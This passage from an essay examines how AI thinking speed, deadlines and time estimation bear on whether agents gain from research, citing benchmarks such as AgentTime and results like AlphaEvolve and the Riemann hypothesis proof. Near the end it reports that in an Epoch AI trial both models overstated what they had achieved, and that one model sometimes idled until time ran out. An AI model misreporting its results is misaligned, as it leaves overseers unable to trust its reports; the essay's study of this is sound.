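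*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured discount rates in language models three to eight times lower than in people, but the models' preferences varied with the context. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that prompts could make some reasoning models choose later rewards. Answers that change this easily are weak evidence of a lasting preference and may mostly reflect how people write about money.

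Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, when only results within the next one to five years counted. The larger sum would arrive too late to count, but the small model they studied most closely chose it about half the time. Only leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the $20,000 95% to 100% of the time. Capable models can therefore follow a calendar deadline they are given, and most users specify tasks with calendar deadlines.

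This evidence gives little reason to think that running a current model faster shortens its horizon. But a model may still lose track of calendar time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to account for the time between messages. Some relied on old information they should have rechecked, and others rechecked information unnecessarily. An agent that is paused during a month of furnace tests needs to check the date when it resumes, or it may start a project it no longer has time to finish by its deadline.

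## Whether short deadlines still reward invention

An agent with a calendar deadline gains from research only if the project breaks even before then. What it can usefully invent in a day, a month or three years depends on how much of the project is spent waiting.

Suppose an agent sorts legal documents, which takes only thinking, and could write a software tool that would make it five times as productive. Writing the tool takes 20 days of thinking at human speed, and testing it takes ten runs of an hour each. Each day of use then gains four extra days of work, so five days of use make up for the 20 days spent writing the tool. A human breaks even after about 25 days. An AI with *s* = 100 writes the tool in under five hours and makes up the lost work in little more than an hour, but the tests still take ten hours, so it breaks even after 16 hours.

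The table compares this tool with two earlier examples: the mathematician's new method for proving theorems, which needs only thought, and the furnace lining.

| Project | Thinking speed (*s*) | Break-even deadline | With one day | With one month | With three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software tool | 1 | 25 days | Loses | Pays | Pays |
| Software tool | 100 | 0.7 days | Pays | Pays | Pays |
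| Method of proof | 1 | 5 years | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| Method of proof | 100 | 18 days | Loses | Pays | Pays |
| Furnace lining | 1 | 6 years | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| Furnace lining | 100 | 2.04 years | Loses | Loses | Pays |

Speed changes which inventions are worth making. At human speed, the method and the lining take about equally long to break even. At *s* = 100, the method breaks even about forty times sooner. A fast thinker with a month left should therefore look for improvements in software and theory rather than in furnaces, which are better left to agents with more time.

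At *s* = 5, which is closer to METR's comparison of AI agents with people, the tool breaks even after 5.4 days, the method after a year and the lining after 2.8 years. An agent at that speed has no reason to start any of them with a day left, but it could benefit from all three with three years left.

Some software is slow to develop. Tests already take up most of the tool's 16 hours. If each run took ten hours instead of one, testing alone would take more than four days, and the tool would come too late for an agent with one day left, however fast the agent thought.

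### When existing methods are good enough

The table assumes that the agent always has more documents to sort, but many tasks are finite. If the whole job takes 50 days at human speed without the tool, a human who starts by writing the tool finishes in 30 days. An AI with *s* = 100 finishes in 12 hours without the tool and would need about 15 hours with it, even if it sorted documents during the tests.

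The AI should skip the tool because ten hours of testing cost it 42 subjective days, nearly the length of the job. The smallest job that justifies the tool is about 25 days of work for a human and 67 for the AI. For a job of fixed size, then, a faster thinker has less reason to invent anything that involves waiting. (The method of proof involves no waiting, so the smallest job that justifies it is the same at every speed.)

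Research also uses thinking time that could have gone into the task. With one day left, the AI has 100 subjective days. If it spends 20 of them on the tool, it gets through 233 days' worth of documents if the tool works and only 80 if it fails.

Whether the gamble is sensible depends on how much the customer needs. Suppose the research has a one-half chance of failing. If the customer needs 90 days' worth of documents by tomorrow, the AI can finish with two hours to spare by working in the ordinary way, so research would only put the order at risk. But if the customer needs 150 days' worth, ordinary work would miss the deadline, while the tool gives the AI an even chance of meeting it. A short deadline can therefore be a reason to do research if existing methods are too slow.

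A second copy of the AI could write the tool while the first sorts documents. This helps if there are spare computers. Otherwise the second copy could have been sorting documents too.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a famous example, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, of an AI that goes beyond existing technology. Asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter that serves only to compute. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis on existing computers. An AI that had started by rebuilding the solar system would have finished much later.

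But hardly anyone knew beforehand that existing computers would be enough. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s in July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. When asked, Claude put the odds of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. An agent that expects its goal to take decades has a good reason to build better tools first, even if it turns out not to need them.

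### AlphaEvolve and Google's computers

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is a real example of software research that produces gains on machines a company already owns. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first version of a program and an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and has a language model modify them. It compiles and scores the results, adds the best correct ones to the database, and repeats. It also keeps some variety among the programs so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

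*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two results AlphaEvolve produced for Google. One was a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide. The other was a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini models, which made that part of the program 23% faster on average. AlphaEvolve found it without a description of the hardware, only by measuring how long each version took.

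A 0.7% gain can quickly save more computing than it took to find when it applies to a whole company. Suppose the search for the new rule used 1% of Google's computing for one day. The rule would save that much in about a day and a half. If the search were ten times as large, the rule would need two weeks, which is still less than a month. For somebody with a single server, the rule would save only 0.7% of that server's computing, which would never make up for the same search.

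The faster matrix multiplication speeds up only the part of training that uses it, so the time for a whole run falls by less than 23%. An agent whose deadline comes before the next training run does not benefit from it.

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator, and by Amdahl's law, the time the evaluator takes to run limits how much time faster thinking can save. Google can test a scheduling rule on records of past jobs, but nobody has a program that can reliably predict how long a new furnace lining will last.

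### Quick proofs and slow benefits

Speed should help most in mathematics. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s, is close to the table's method of proof. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that people expected the formalization to take years and that Claude did it in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems along the way.

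The Next Web reports that one mathematician holds a five-year grant for the same work. Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but this ratio doesn't measure *s*, because dozens of Claude agents shared the work and none needed to sleep. The grant-holder thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalization can now do. An agent that wanted a formal proof would have had it by the eleventh day, but for an agent that wanted new mathematics, the main benefit is probably that later formalizations can build on the 30,300 theorems.

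OpenAI's results on open problems took even less computing. In October 2026 the company published several hundred at once, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each used, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That figure measures computing rather than clock time, since a company can divide the work among copies.

The three-hour figure also excludes failed attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and obtained results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions, or one full solution for every 17 attempts. If failed attempts used about as much computing as successful ones, each full solution took roughly 50 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking instead of three. At the paper's very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, each full solution would then cost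 between $1,700 and $17,000.

An agent that wants as many theorems as possible by tomorrow could still prove many at this rate by working on thousands of problems at once. But if it needs one particular theorem by then, it has about a 6% chance of proving it, assuming the problem is as hard as the average one on OpenAI's list.

Quick discovery has not always led to quick practical gains. One example is OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly. The work was on how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. The ordinary method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations, and a method from 1969 takes about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. By 2024, decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371.

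OpenAI then settled the question in about two months. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, gives the dates. OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Its paper of 24 November proved that no method can do better. Other researchers quickly built on the October result. By the end of that month, Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, had published an explicit algorithm.

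Even so, Maier expects no change in practical computing. The exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and a method with a small exponent can be slow at every size that people use. Suppose the new method takes a million times *n*<sup>2.25</sup> operations, while the 1969 method takes *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. The new method is then faster only when

*n*<sup>0.56</sup> > 1,000,000

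which means matrices with more than about 50 billion rows. No computer could store one. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to Google's matrix multiplication left the exponent as it was and was useful straight away.

The proof that 9/4 is the limit could still save time, but only for an agent that would otherwise have looked for a smaller exponent.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's own timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and reaches the proof on 16 November, less than six weeks later. The whole project took longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s description of months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's guidance.

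Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, and by 21 November four separate machine checks had all finished without errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A laboratory result of similar importance would probably have taken months to repeat.

The practical gain so far is close to zero. Encryption often relies on prime numbers, but Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) says the proof changes "nothing at all" for it. A program that creates keys for RSA, a common encryption method, tries random numbers until it finds primes. It needs only a rough estimate of how many tries this will take, which a theorem from 1896 already provides. About one in 710 numbers with 1,024 binary digits is prime. The Riemann hypothesis gives a more exact count than the program needs.

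Mathematicians had also assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so anyone could already use it in practice. Pure mathematics gained much more. Williams mentions hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and the proof immediately turned many of those conditional results into theorems. It therefore benefited agents that value theorems right away, but has not yet helped those that want faster computers or lower fuel bills.

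The proof may contain ideas useful elsewhere, but Williams thinks its length and rough state make it too early to tell. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that working out the ideas will take years. AI could shorten that time. On 25 November, five days after the release, a version with only 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it. Rubinstein has also used several AI models to draft a guide for human readers, which grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. But people won't necessarily understand a shorter proof, and the guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

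### What agents do with more time

The argument from thinking speed assumes that an agent can turn extra subjective time into results. Researchers have tested this by giving agents different amounts of time for the same task. RE-Bench (2024), an early example, compared AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks at several time limits.

The much newer *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office work and automated research. The researchers asked three models to work on each task for three different lengths of time, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours across the tasks. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. A hidden cutoff stopped the models at twice the longest requested time, but nothing else forced them to stop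 on time.

| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | How much longer it ran when asked for 16 times as long | Tasks on which the longest request raised the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 23% to 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 23% to 25% |

For a task that needs only thinking, working 16 times as long is equivalent to thinking 16 times as fast. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, the extra time did not change the score. Astra used far more of the extra time than Fable but improved on about the same share of tasks, so Astra seems to have gained little from most of its extra hours.

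Part of the reason is that the models did not always use the time for new work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 158 of Astra's runs and found that in 74 of them it mostly re-checked earlier work, which can be worthwhile. In 14, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up instead of looking for a better method.

More time sometimes helped a great deal. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Fable also adjusted its working time much better on open-ended tasks, such as improving an algorithm, where it could always do more. Research is usually open-ended, so the average over all 222 tasks probably understates how much extra time helps a researcher. But only four tasks included requests for more than 8.3 hours of work, so the results are weak evidence about projects that take weeks.

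These results weaken the argument from speed but don't refute it. Thinking ten times faster may be much less than ten times as valuable, because many tasks are either already finished or beyond the model's ability. Such an agent would gain more from an invention that made an impossible task possible than from additional hours of the same kind of work.

### Whether models can tell how much time they have

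An agent deciding whether research will bring a benefit before a deadline has to estimate how long the research will take. Language models are poor at this. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested models from four families on 68 tasks and found that their time estimates were four to seven times the actual duration. The models often predicted minutes, as a person might, for tasks they finished in seconds. On tasks with several steps, the estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

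The newer models in AgentTime did somewhat better, although the tasks were different. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. In a preliminary study, Fable 5's time estimates for a skilled professional were about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. These estimates therefore seem to be right that the models are faster than people, but unreliable about how much faster.

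Such errors could lead an agent to reject worthwhile research. If an AI overestimates the time it needs for everything by a factor of three, it will treat a 30-day deadline as if it were 10 days. In the table's example, the AI would reject the method of proof, which breaks even after 18 days. It might also conclude that it could not finish a job by existing methods when it easily could.

When a developer speeds up a model, as in Ultrafast mode, whatever the model has learned about how long its work takes becomes wrong. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko propose testing whether models estimate durations better if they know their own generation speed.

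Models are better at judging how much time has already passed, if they have evidence to work from. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a finished task had taken, Sol's typical error was 7%, because the records of its work contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, Sol was off by a factor of more than five, and Fable and Astra by a factor of about 2.6. When models had a tool that reported the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact.

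A clock helps a model meet a deadline only if the model checks it. On one hard question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It then counted the 75 seconds from that point and answered after 15 minutes. If the request had been a real deadline, Fable would have missed it before its first time check.

A model may also know the time and still not act on it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* stated the elapsed time in each message. Most models got no better at deciding when to check information again, and the few that did improved by at most 4%. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated the terms of a job offer under a time limit. They did not reliably adapt to the deadline when they were told about it only at the start.

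Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, found more encouragingly that models gave shorter answers without losing accuracy when users said they were in a hurry. How well models handled time pressure varied with their size and reasoning ability.

Models have probably become better at keeping to a requested time since these studies. Astra worked for at least 95% of the requested time in 97% of its runs and seldom overran by much. The gap between Astra and Fable remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software each model works through, so it comes mainly from the models. Developers could probably train other models to do the same. But planning research requires forecasts, and Astra's forecasts of how long its own tasks would take were still wrong by a typical factor of 2.9. Until models forecast better, they will need people or ordinary scheduling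 software to judge whether a project can produce useful results in time.

### What unfinished research is worth

All the calculations so far assume that research is worthless if it isn't finished by the deadline. That is right when the goal expires. If Gallow's agent has to deliver milk today, a half-finished design for a faster vehicle will be useless tomorrow. But sometimes only the agent's time runs out, for instance because a company is about to replace it, and somebody else will continue to pursue the same goal.

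Claude's earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis shows that a failed project can still produce something useful. In August 2026, Anthropic described a new, smaller result that came out of the attempt. Claude offered to write it up, and two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined it. It is unclear whether this result contributed to the proof in November. However, Alpöge's timeline begins with a result from OpenAI, so the final proof probably drew on another organisation's published research.

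The furnace lining example illustrates the value of a handover. Suppose an AI with *s* = 100 expects its owner to replace it in two and a half months. It has time for the two weeks of thinking and two of the six rounds of tests, which together cost $3 million. If its successor continues from there, the lining comes into use two and a half months sooner than if the successor had started from scratch. This saves about $2.1 million of fuel, and the successor doesn't have to spend the $3 million again.

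If the successor ignores the work, the $3 million is lost. The AI should therefore start only if the chance that its successor will use the results is above about 60%:

3 / (3 + 2.1) ≈ 0.59

The chance could be lower than that if the owner drops the project or the successor has a different goal. Current models do not need to share a deep goal for a handover to work, because a user can give the next model the same task and the old notes. The successor may also know a better approach, in which case the old tests would no longer be relevant.

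If the successor thinks at *s* = 1,000, it can repeat the two weeks of thinking in a day and a half, but it would still need two months to repeat the tests. An agent that is about to be replaced by a faster one should therefore start the slow experiments as early as it can and leave as much of the remaining thinking as possible to its successor. An agent that must collect the gains itself should instead avoid slow experiments when time is short.

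The successor must also be able to trust the results. Claude and an Anthropic employee formalized the August result in Lean, so anyone can check it by running a program. Notes on a furnace test can't be checked that way, and in Epoch AI's trial of AI research, both models overstated what they had achieved. If the successor has to repeat one of the two rounds to check it, the handover saves a month and a half instead of two and a half months.
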